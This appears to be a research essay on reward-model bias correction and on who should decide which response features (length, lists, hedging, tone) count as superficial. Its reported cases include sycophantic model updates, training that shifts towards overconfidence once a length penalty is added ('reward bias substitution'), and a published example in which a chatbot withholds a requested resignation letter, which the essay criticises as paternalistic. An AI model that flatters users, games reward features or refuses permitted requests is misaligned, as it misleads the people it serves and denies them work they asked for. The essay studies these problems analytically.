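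| Arena-StyleConflict | visitors' votes | the loser is longer and has at least as much formatting |

Using human votes doesn't remove the designer's influence, because the designer still chooses which votes to keep. In the Chatbot Arena data that Zhang and colleagues examined, preferred answers averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160. Arena-StyleConflict draws on a later collection of Arena votes but keeps only those for the shorter answer.

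Correctness is better evidence of whether style misleads a reward model. BiasReducer raised average accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench from 40.9% to 48.0% in mathematics and from 32.4% to 43.7% in programming. The wrong answers there are wrong by any standard, so Liu and colleagues were right that style had misled these reward models. The scores don't show whether headings help a reader when both answers are correct.

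A test with the feature on one side can also hide the difference between ignoring a feature and penalising it. Zhou and colleagues trained reward models on extra examples in which the rejected answer contained both a subtle error and an emphasised bias feature, and compared them with models trained in the ordinary way:

| Reward model | Training | Accuracy on original pairs | Accuracy on rewritten pairs |
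|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | ordinary | 77.0% | 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | with bias examples | 75.5% | 80.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ordinary | 79.8% | 60.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | with bias examples | 77.2% | 83.7% |

The retrained models were 5.0 and 6.5 points more accurate on the rewritten pairs, in which the features had been moved from the winner to the loser. This suggests that the models had learned to mark the features down, since ignoring them should have left accuracy about the same. The filter may explain part of the increase, because it kept only rewritten pairs that another model judged as expected. On JudgeBench, which according to *BiasScope* pairs an objectively correct answer with a subtly incorrect one, accuracy fell from 60.9% to 58.3% for Qwen and from 60.6% to 56.6% for Llama. With 620 pairs, drops of this size could be due to chance.

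### Five features and a human majority

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did ask people about the rewritten answers. They examined length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote that version to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

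On average, the models' preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The models favored some features more often than people did. Reward models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people preferred it 33.7% of the time. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%.

But the 39.4% also includes noise in the human votes. The researchers scored agreement as 1 when a panel was unanimous and two thirds when it split two to one. Agreement was 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy. Three people tossing coins would average 75%, although the comparison is rough because participants could also declare a tie. Another three people might easily have reversed the majority on many of these pairs, so even an ideal model's choices would often have differed from the majority's. The overall preference for shorter answers is more reliable because it rests on all the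 pairs.

Models came closest to people on structure. Reward models preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time, people did so about as often, and the two disagreed on only about 13% of pairs. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, since two judges who each chose the structured version 90% of the time would disagree on only 18% of pairs even if their choices were unrelated. Still, the similar rates mean that the models weren't exaggerating people's preference for lists.

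The reward models' training data show a similar pattern. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, annotators chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one answer was structured. They chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one had it, even though participants clearly disliked jargon in the controlled rewrites. This is probably because technical terms tend to appear in answers that are good for other reasons. The controlled rewrites supported the suspicion about jargon but not the one about structure, so preference data can sometimes show that a designer is wrong, at least about what people like.

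Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained reward models against all five features. They took pairs in which neither answer had the feature, added it to the rejected answer, and labelled the original preferred answer the winner. These examples can only teach a model to like the feature less. That doesn't fit the researchers' own standard, under which an ideal model would prefer each feature about as often as people do. The table shows how people had chosen and what the training changed, in percentage points:

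| Feature | What people preferred | Change in models' preference for the feature | Change in conflict with people (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jargon | the plain version, 79% | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | the shorter version, 66% | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Vagueness | mostly the specific version | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Sycophancy | split about evenly | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
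| Structure | the structured version, about as often as the models | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

The human majority supported training against jargon and length but not against structure, and it was neutral on sycophancy. There was no outside majority on vagueness, because the questions were about language-processing research and three of the researchers judged the answers themselves. They had the expertise, but they had already decided that vagueness was a fault.

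Conflict with people's judgments rose for structure and sycophancy, though both increases are within the margin of error. Bharadwaj and colleagues attributed the increases to overcorrection and left both features out when they trained a combined correction. Evidence should change a designer's list of superficial features in this way, but the researchers had that evidence only because they had collected votes on each feature. RewardBench scores hardly moved, so a designer who checked only that benchmark would have seen nothing wrong with training against structure.

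A designer could still justify training against sycophancy by citing the user experiments described earlier, which suggest that people can like an answer that makes them less willing to repair a relationship. But that justification depends on evidence of harm, and the conflict between models and voters does not strengthen it.

### A length penalty that raised confidence

A correction can also fail by the designer's own standards without the benchmark showing it. Lamparth and colleagues, for example, trained Llama-3.2-3B with length penalties of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, and repeated each run four times. Answers averaged 170 tokens with the heaviest penalty, compared with 204 without one, so the correction would have passed a length test.

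Other measures got worse. The model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and the probability that it was more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one fell from 0.72 to 0.65. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open trivia questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, and sycophancy didn't change significantly. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor trivia accuracy, so the penalty was responsible.

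Lamparth and colleagues call this "reward bias substitution". They argue that features such as length and confidence are correlated, so when a designer removes one source of reward, training shifts towards another. The large loss of accuracy came with a large penalty. In JudgeBiasBench's original pairs, the same reward model scored preferred answers 9.15 points above rejected ones on average, so cutting 100 tokens raised the reward nearly as much as writing the better answer. A milder penalty might reduce accuracy much less.

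Something similar can happen inside a reward model. Zhang and colleagues tested one before and after other researchers had fine-tuned it to reduce several biases. Its preference for bold type fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

### Why a fixed test set can't tell

Lamparth and colleagues classify the results of a correction by whether the true quality of the trained language model's answers rises or falls, and whether any other spurious feature shifts.

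| True quality | No other spurious feature shifts | Another spurious feature shifts |
|---|---|---|
| rises | success | contaminated success |
| stays the same | no effect | substitution |
| falls | overcorrection | harmful substitution |

They prove that scores on a fixed set of answers can't reliably distinguish success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. The proof works roughly like this:

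1. A test on fixed answers depends only on those answers and the scores they receive.
2. The result of training also depends on the language model that training starts from, because the reward only reweights that model's existing probabilities.
3. It is therefore possible to keep the test set, the reward and the correction the same and change only the starting model. Every test score stays the same, but the trained models differ.
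4. Lamparth and colleagues construct four starting models for which one and the same correction leads to the four different results.

The effect of a correction depends heavily on the starting model, as an invented example shows. Suppose a reward scores a blunt answer and a longer, hedged one equally, because a bonus for length offsets the penalty for hedging. A correction removes the bonus, which puts the blunt answer ahead by 0.2. With the KL penalty weight β at 0.1, the correction multiplies the odds of the blunt answer by e², or 7.4. A language model that would otherwise have been blunt 0.1% of the time becomes blunt 0.7% of the time, while one that would have been blunt 30% of the time becomes blunt 76% of the time.

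The theorem holds even if the test includes the true quality of every answer, so better labels don't solve the problem. It applies to both RewardBench and RM-Bench. However, it shows only that such cases exist, so test scores may still be informative in practice. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench scores and the performance of language models trained with the same reward models, although the evidence was borderline (p = 0.07). They cite a correlation of 0.21 for RewardBench.

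Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning, and none reported enough evidence to establish success. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting. Twelve reported that answers improved after training or selection but didn't track the other spurious features. The remaining thirteen didn't measure the change in true quality after training or selection.

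Two of the five belong in that group because of new tests by Lamparth and colleagues. They tested a method that some of them had developed, and also the regression of Huang and colleagues, which subtracts the part of a score that length predicts. On AlpacaEval, the regression cut the average strength of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037 across pooled answers to all prompts. But best-of-N selection compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts, four of the five reward models ended up favouring shorter answers, three of them with a stronger correlation than before the correction. On school mathematics problems, all five models ended up favouring longer answers. Quality, measured by win rate on AlpacaEval, improved in two cases and fell in two.

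As a remedy, Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the corrected reward to select answers or to briefly train a language model, with at least two different starting models. They also recommend then reporting correctness and any change in length, confidence and sycophancy. BiasReducer's developers partly did this. In addition to the length changes described earlier, they reported that the rate of sycophantic answers was 4% with the edited reward and 8% with the original for one language model, and 3% and 11% for another. Their main training results don't include expressed confidence, although it is on their feature list.

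This remedy would catch many corrections that miss their target, and it requires few resources, but it can't show that the target was right. To apply the classification, a designer has to supply a measure of true quality and a list of spurious features. In the length experiment, the same result counts as harmful substitution if confidence is spurious and as overcorrection if confidence is part of an answer's quality. Lamparth and colleagues also acknowledge that their checks can rule out substitution only among the features that someone measured.

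### Replies to the argument

Some features are irrelevant on any reasonable view, and a designer can list them without preference data. JudgeBiasBench includes the position of an answer on the page and statements of race and gender. For example, the author's gender has no bearing on whether a sum is correct. When Zhou and colleagues added a statement of race to the better answer, seven reward models reversed between 18% and 55% of the verdicts they had got right. However, a chatbot that begins with "I am black" is making a false claim about itself, and a judge might mark it down for that, so comparing statements of different races would be a cleaner test. Ignoring such features is still uncontroversial, and the designer-bias argument has little force for them. It matters for layout, warmth, hedging and length, which can help a reader.

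Another reply is that designers may know users' interests better than hurried annotators do. Annotators do make mistakes, such as missing errors in text that sounds assertive. The participants in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* received a dollar for three to four minutes' work, although each could judge only three pairs per feature and had to explain every choice. But for the reply to hold, designers must also make fewer mistakes than annotators about the feature in question, and none of these studies tests that. One test would be whether people make fewer errors when they follow the designers' favourite version of a set of instructions. The researchers who judged vagueness had 85.7% agreement, higher than the paid participants had on any other feature, but people with the same training and the same hypothesis might well agree that much even if they were wrong.

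The reply I find most persuasive is that imposing no invariance isn't neutral either. It keeps the tastes of the annotators, whom the developer also chose, and training tends to exaggerate those tastes. Zhang and colleagues point out that users' real preferences are the target, but a small group of annotators stands in for them. Even if users do like lists, a language model can add a list more easily than it can improve the content, so training can turn a mild preference into a list in every answer, and a designer who does nothing is also responsible for that result.

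This is a good reason to correct exaggerated preferences, but it doesn't justify removing every preference on the list. The reward models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* favored length and jargon much more than people did, so a correction could bring them closer to what people wanted. Their preference for structure already matched people's choices, and making them indifferent to lists would have replaced a taste most participants shared with one few of them held.

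## Who should decide

Training a reward model to ignore whether a response uses lists overrules the annotators who preferred lists. Whether a designer may do that depends on what purpose the annotators' judgements were meant to serve, which developers seldom state. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that an annotator's judgement can play.

### Extension, evidence and authority

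Under *extension*, annotators try to answer as the designer would, because the designer has no time to judge thousands of pairs of responses. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged in 2022 that they were aligning InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions, to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They tended to reject annotators who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

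Under *evidence*, annotators help the designer learn a plain fact, such as whether a dose is right, or a fact about people, such as whether most readers find a phrase rude. Under *authority*, the annotators' choice settles the matter, as a legislature's vote does, even if there was no correct answer to find. Coyne argues that being hired to annotate does not by itself give anyone authority. A group might have some if it were a random or representative sample of the population and the developer had agreed to be bound by its decisions.

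Suppose 100 annotators compare two versions of the earlier answer about ibuprofen, and 70 choose the one without the warning about stomach ulcers. What the designer may do next depends on their role:

| Role | What the 70 votes show | May the designer still reward the warning? |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Most annotators misjudged what the designer wanted | Yes, without further argument |
| Evidence about a fact | Some reason to think the warning is unnecessary | Yes, if better evidence outweighs the votes, such as a pharmacist's |
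| Evidence about preferences | Roughly 70% of such people prefer the answer without it | Yes, but not while claiming to follow what people prefer |
| Authority | The group has decided against the warning | No, unless the group exceeded its powers |

The role also determines how a designer should combine votes. Majority labels exaggerate a shared taste, but they work better for questions of fact. If each annotator has a 60% chance of being right about a fact, and they judge independently, a majority of 101 is right 98% of the time. But if a confident tone lowers each annotator's chance to 40%, the majority is right only about 2% of the time.

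When developers mix the roles, Coyne writes, vague instructions such as to pick the "helpful" answer leave some annotators guessing at company policy while others go by their own views. Coyne suggests that this partly explains why annotators agree so little. If so, some disagreements over verbosity come from the instructions, and a researcher who reads only the answers would not notice this.

A developer can also claim to follow independent judges while still controlling the outcome, which makes it look less responsible than it is. By Coyne's distinction, the doctoral students who checked the rewrites in JudgeBiasBench were extending the researchers' judgement about which features are irrelevant, not giving independent evidence for it.

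### Designers who publish their rules

Coyne would leave most questions of style to designers, because whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral has no correct answer and the company has a stake in how its product talks. Leaving the choice with the company also makes clear who is responsible for it. The argument is persuasive for emoji and exclamation marks, but less so for politeness. Coyne counts whether a tone is "culturally appropriate" as a community standard, and designers need evidence from the community to judge that. Length and hedging can change what a user learns, so they are not purely matters of style.

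Critics can object that a few employees would choose for everyone, and that users have no say under Coyne's argument from ownership. Designers can reply that published rules at least let outsiders object. OpenAI has published its *Model Spec*, a description of how its models should behave, since 2024. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose changes, and staff from many departments approve the final text.

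The version that OpenAI (2025) published in October 2025, and has revised since, covers most of the disputed features:

| Feature | Intended behaviour | What overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging | Express uncertainty when it would or should affect what the user does, normally in words and not percentages | Context or an instruction |
| Agreement | Keep the facts the same however the user phrases the question, and don't flatter | An explicit instruction |
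| The user's decisions | Point out a conflict with the user's long-term goals, then respect the decision | Context or an instruction |
| Tone and style | Follow sensible defaults | Context or an instruction |

Hedging is in the same category as tone, so an impatient message might be enough to make the model stop hedging. The model would still have to give the warning about ulcers, because OpenAI counts deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding as a form of lying. The rule against lying is stronger, and only an explicit instruction can override it.

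OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes of answering a question:

confident right answer > hedged right answer > no answer > hedged wrong answer > confident wrong answer

A reward that ignored hedging would contradict this ranking, because it would score the first two outcomes equally. Like the similar ranking that Fein and colleagues used, this one doesn't specify how far apart the scores should be. Once a model can also decline to answer, those gaps determine whether hedging is ever its best choice. If a designer scores the five outcomes 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, a model with a probability p of being right can expect 4p from a confident answer, 1 + 2p from a hedged one and 2 from declining. A confident answer is best when p is above 50% and declining is best when p is below 50%, so hedging is never better than both alternatives. If a confident wrong answer scores −4 instead of 0, the scores still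 follow the published ranking, but hedging becomes the best choice when p is between 50% and 83%.

The published examples often reveal more than the rules. In one, a user asks for help writing a letter to resign from their job the next day. OpenAI marks drafting it immediately as a violation, because the user had earlier said that saving for a home was a priority. The approved reply suggests alternatives instead of providing a draft. This is hard to reconcile with respecting the user's decision. A critic of paternalism could fairly challenge it, but nobody outside the company could if the example were only in the training data.

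Anthropic takes similar positions in its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026. The company wants Claude to express exactly as much confidence as it has, rules out flattery and white lies, and treats unnecessary caveats as a fault.

### What the published rules leave out

OpenAI calls the *Model Spec* "an interface, not an implementation". The document describes intended behaviour but leaves out the details of training, which would include any list of features to correct for and the strength of each correction. A reader can learn that OpenAI wants its models to express uncertainty, but not whether any of its reward models subtracts points for the word "may".

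Published rules on response length can leave much to be decided in the product. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, which accompanied the first version in 2024, listed being "thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits" as a default behaviour. In its *Model Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI announced that an update in May had reduced "overly long or bullet-heavy responses". It attributes an update in March, which reduced unnecessary caveats among other things, to user feedback. Like "padding", the words "overly" and "unnecessary" are already judgements. The notes don't explain how OpenAI decided which caveats were unnecessary, or whether the users who complained were typical.

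According to the same notes, OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model in June 2025, less than a week after releasing it. The company had meant to improve the length of responses, but its monitoring tools detected an increase in content flags.

Publishing a rule also doesn't guarantee that a model follows it. *SpecEval* (2025) points out that the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 broke OpenAI's published rules. OpenAI concedes that its models don't yet fully match the *Model Spec*. In March 2026 it released tests to measure the gap, covering style and honesty as well as safety (Guo and Wolfe, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, 2026).

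Despite these gaps, published rules are a good way to settle how a chatbot should handle agreement and the user's right to decide, because a company can state those principles in a paragraph and defend them. The right length for an answer about jump-starting a car, however, depends on who is asking.

### Annotators by majority

Annotators have read both answers, and a majority vote gives nobody's taste special weight. But annotators are rarely the people who will use the answer, and a feature that misleads one of them is likely to mislead many. Having them vote on controlled rewrites, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, partly addresses this objection because it at least isolates the feature. Majority votes are most credible for layout and jargon, because readers can usually tell whether a list or a technical term makes a text easier to follow.

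Social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision, gives some support to voting on length. Suppose each reader has a favourite length and likes an answer less the further it is from that length. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that the median favourite then beats every other option in a majority vote. If five readers want 50, 60, 100, 400 and 500 words, the 100-word answer beats each of the other four by three votes to two. But the two readers who want a full explanation get at most a quarter of the length they wanted.

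Voting works less well when features depend on one another. Suppose three annotators each want a different combination:

| Annotator | Detailed | Warm | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | yes | yes | no |
| Second | yes | no | yes |
| Third | no | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes |

Voting on one feature at a time produces an answer that is detailed, warm and hedged, which none of the three wanted. Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker described this problem in *The Paradox of Multiple Elections* (1998). It complicates Coyne's main recommendation to collect judgements on each quality separately, with annotators and instructions suited to that quality. Coyne accepts that someone must then weigh the qualities against one another, and adds that designers face the same choice of roles for that decision. Having annotators compare whole answers avoids the paradox, but the designer then can't tell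 which feature they were voting for.

### Subject experts

Unlike most annotators, a pharmacist can judge whether a warning about ulcers is warranted. Experts are therefore the best source of evidence on hedging and expressed confidence when there is no answer key. But experts don't necessarily know what a reader needs, and they also disagree about what a good answer is, as shown by the three psychiatrists who rated identical answers so differently.

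Designers can reduce both problems by asking narrower questions. Instead of asking a pharmacist which answer is better, which leaves room for their taste in prose, designers can ask whether a warning is true and whether leaving it out could lead a patient to do something unsafe. Those questions are about facts in the pharmacist's own field. Coyne adds that people in a particular situation may be the only ones who can foresee how an answer would harm them. On that view, someone who has had a bleeding ulcer also has a kind of expertise.

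Experts generally have less claim to decide on tone. One exception is conversations with people in crisis, because how a sentence affects them is partly a clinical question. According to OpenAI's release notes, mental health experts guided an October 2025 update meant to calm conversations with people in distress while keeping the language supportive.

### Each user

The decision affects users, and if each can have a different style, they don't need to agree on which is best. The main danger is that a system that learns from users' reactions can also learn to flatter them, as PRISM-X suggests. Designers can limit this by personalising only some features, as Movva and colleagues did with lists, and by giving users explicit settings. ChatGPT users can already choose a base style and adjust its warmth and use of emoji.

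A setting of this kind is incompatible with strict invariance. If a reward model ignores warmth, it gives warm and plain answers the same score even when the user has asked for warmth, so it can't train a language model to follow the setting. The reward has to depend on the request:

r(x, s, warm answer) > r(x, s, plain answer) when the setting s is "warm"

and the reverse when it is "plain", where x is the prompt.

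Users have the strongest case for deciding length, layout and tone, because a bad choice mostly affects them and is easy to undo. They should also have a say in how an answer expresses doubt. One person may want "70% likely" and another "probably", though the wording doesn't change how likely the statement is to be true.

### Members of the public

Some people affected by a chatbot's answers never use it, such as a friend who doesn't get an apology because the chatbot sided with the user. This is the best reason to involve the wider public. The usual objection is that the public can agree only on principles too general to determine whether a reward model should penalise the word "perhaps".

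The best-known attempt partly supports this. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an online platform that groups people by how they vote and identifies statements with support across the groups. The researchers removed unsuitable and duplicate statements, turned the widely supported ones into principles, and trained a language model on them. They compared this model with one trained on principles that Anthropic had written.

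About half of the ideas in the two lists overlapped. The public's list put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. The model trained on it showed less social bias than the other model across nine categories, such as age and disability, and did about as well on language and mathematics tests. People who compared the two models found them about equally helpful and harmless. Anthropic later added a principle on accessibility from this research to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

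So the public's input changed a model measurably and had a small effect on a product. But the participants voted on general rules, and how those rules applied to any pair of answers depended on a language model. A call for "balanced" information could favour more hedging, longer answers or neither. Anthropic was also free to adopt one principle and leave the others, so the participants gave evidence but had no authority in Coyne's sense. OpenAI credits public input for several improvements to the *Model Spec* in September 2025, but it too kept the final decision.

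A public panel could judge specific rewrites instead of general principles. It would be too slow to work through a long list of features, but it could consider how far a chatbot should take the user's side in a quarrel, since doing so can harm other people. Representative sampling isn't enough to protect small groups. A random panel of 100 has a 37% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 1% of the population. Coyne therefore distinguishes a representative panel, which mirrors the population, from a diverse one, which includes a wide range of people whatever their numbers. A panel on dialect or honorifics would need to be diverse.

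### A language model

A language model can process far more answers than any panel and may find features that no designer thought of. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to turn preference data into a short list of readable principles. For each pair of answers, the model proposes rules that would explain the annotator's choice, such as "select the more polite output". A program groups similar rules and keeps one from each group. The model then applies each remaining rule to the data, and the researchers keep the rules that best reproduce the original choices.

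Findeis and colleagues tested whether the lists captured more than the model's own preferences by reversing the labels in a set of human preference data. A language model agreed with 34% of the reversed labels without a list and 61% with one. An older model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, did no better than chance with lists written by GPT-4o, apparently because its own preferences overrode them. A designer who uses a language model to apply the rules should therefore check that the model follows them.

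The method describes what annotators rewarded, so it would list a preference for made-up references as readily as one for clarity. Findeis and colleagues also note that different lists can fit the same data. By default, they discard any rule that is relevant to less than 10% of the pairs, to avoid rules that are too specific. This matters a great deal for hedging, because a rule such as "prefer the answer that warns people with ulcers" would almost always be discarded, although it could matter more than all the rules they keep.

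A more capable model would be better at deciding which features are superficial, but OpenAI argues that intelligence alone can't determine which trade-offs to make between values. It also warns that if the only rule were to be "helpful and safe", people would have no way to debate where the boundaries should lie. These arguments support letting language models draft feature lists in plain words for people to edit, but not letting the models approve the result.

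### Making a feature list open to challenge

Different parties have the best claim to decide on different features, so a developer has to divide up the decisions and will give some of them to the wrong party. Health services face a similar problem when people disagree about which treatments to fund. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin proposed in 1997 that such decisions should be public, rest on reasons that the people affected can recognise as relevant, and be open to appeal, and that someone should enforce these conditions. Developers could apply the same conditions to the list of features that a reward model is trained to ignore.

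The first step is to publish the list with reasons. Each entry would include a definition of the feature, an example of the rewrite, the strength of the correction, and the evidence that would lead the designer to remove the entry. This would be useful even if no outsider read it. Bell and Wang observe that developers usually start with only a loose idea of what they want a model to compute, and OpenAI reports that its staff often reach consensus once they write down the trade-offs precisely.

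Developers would have to reverse a trend towards secrecy. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis which found that after 2022 the makers of major models almost entirely stopped reporting who their annotators were or how they trained them. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whose preferences a correction overrides.

Designers can then ask the people affected whether a rewrite changed the quality of the answer, and report each group's results separately. Xu and colleagues recommend methods from survey research, such as recruiting to quotas and reweighting the results to match the target population. Reweighting gives a better estimate of the average, but it can't recover the views of a group missing from the sample. Designers can also limit an invariance to the tasks or users for which the evidence supports it.

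### Working it through for hedging

Suppose a designer proposes that a reward model should ignore hedging in medical answers. Writing the entry would show that one rule won't do, because the four kinds of hedge need different treatment:

| Kind of hedge | Proposed treatment | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Reports uncertainty | Reward it when it matches the state of the evidence | Readers draw the wrong conclusion from it |
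| States a condition | Reward it when true and relevant | Experts find it false or trivial |
| Is a courtesy | Ignore it, unless the user or the language calls for it | Readers take offence without it, or misunderstand the advice |
| Protects the speaker | Ignore it | Some users act on it |

Researchers could test these entries using OpenAI's rule of thumb that a model should express uncertainty when this would or should influence the user. They could delete one hedge from an answer, show each participant either the original or the edited version, and ask what they would do next. Showing both versions side by side would draw attention to the missing sentence. The participants' responses would help measure whether the hedge influences people, and pharmacists could then judge whether it should.

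The researchers would need to report the results by group. Suppose that 5% of participants have had an ulcer, and that deleting the warning raises the share of them who would take ibuprofen from 30% to 80%. Among everyone else, the share rises from 79% to 80%. The average effect is

0.05 × 50 + 0.95 × 1 ≈ 3.5 percentage points

A designer who treated any average effect under 5 points as negligible would classify the warning as superficial. Reporting results separately for participants with ulcers would reveal the 50-point effect. About 50 of 1,000 participants would have had an ulcer, which is enough to detect an effect of that size. For rarer conditions, the researchers would have to recruit people who have them.

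If the standard disclaimer turns out to have no effect on anyone, the designer can add a limited invariance:

r(x, y) = r(x, y′) whenever y and y′ differ only in a standard disclaimer and x belongs to C

where C is the set of prompts that the tests covered. The tied pairs used in training would then come only from C, and would leave the other kinds of hedge alone. Someone still has to sort the hedges, and each piece of real advice that they mistake for a disclaimer adds a training example that treats it as filler.

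The rule could also depend on the user. Someone who writes "skip the caveats" has given a good reason to drop the courtesies and the disclaimer. But that person may not know that one of the caveats applies to them, so the answer should keep the warning about ulcers, perhaps in a shorter form.

Suppose a patients' group objects to the entry on disclaimers. It has found that many recent immigrants don't know a pharmacist will advise them for free, and that the line about pharmacists prompts some of them to ask one. Under the published terms, this kind of evidence should overturn the entry. The designer could remove medical questions from C, or keep the rule and publish the objection next to the reasons for rejecting it. If the designer can still say no, the group is only providing evidence. To give the group authority, the developer would have to agree beforehand to restore the line if its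 members voted for it.
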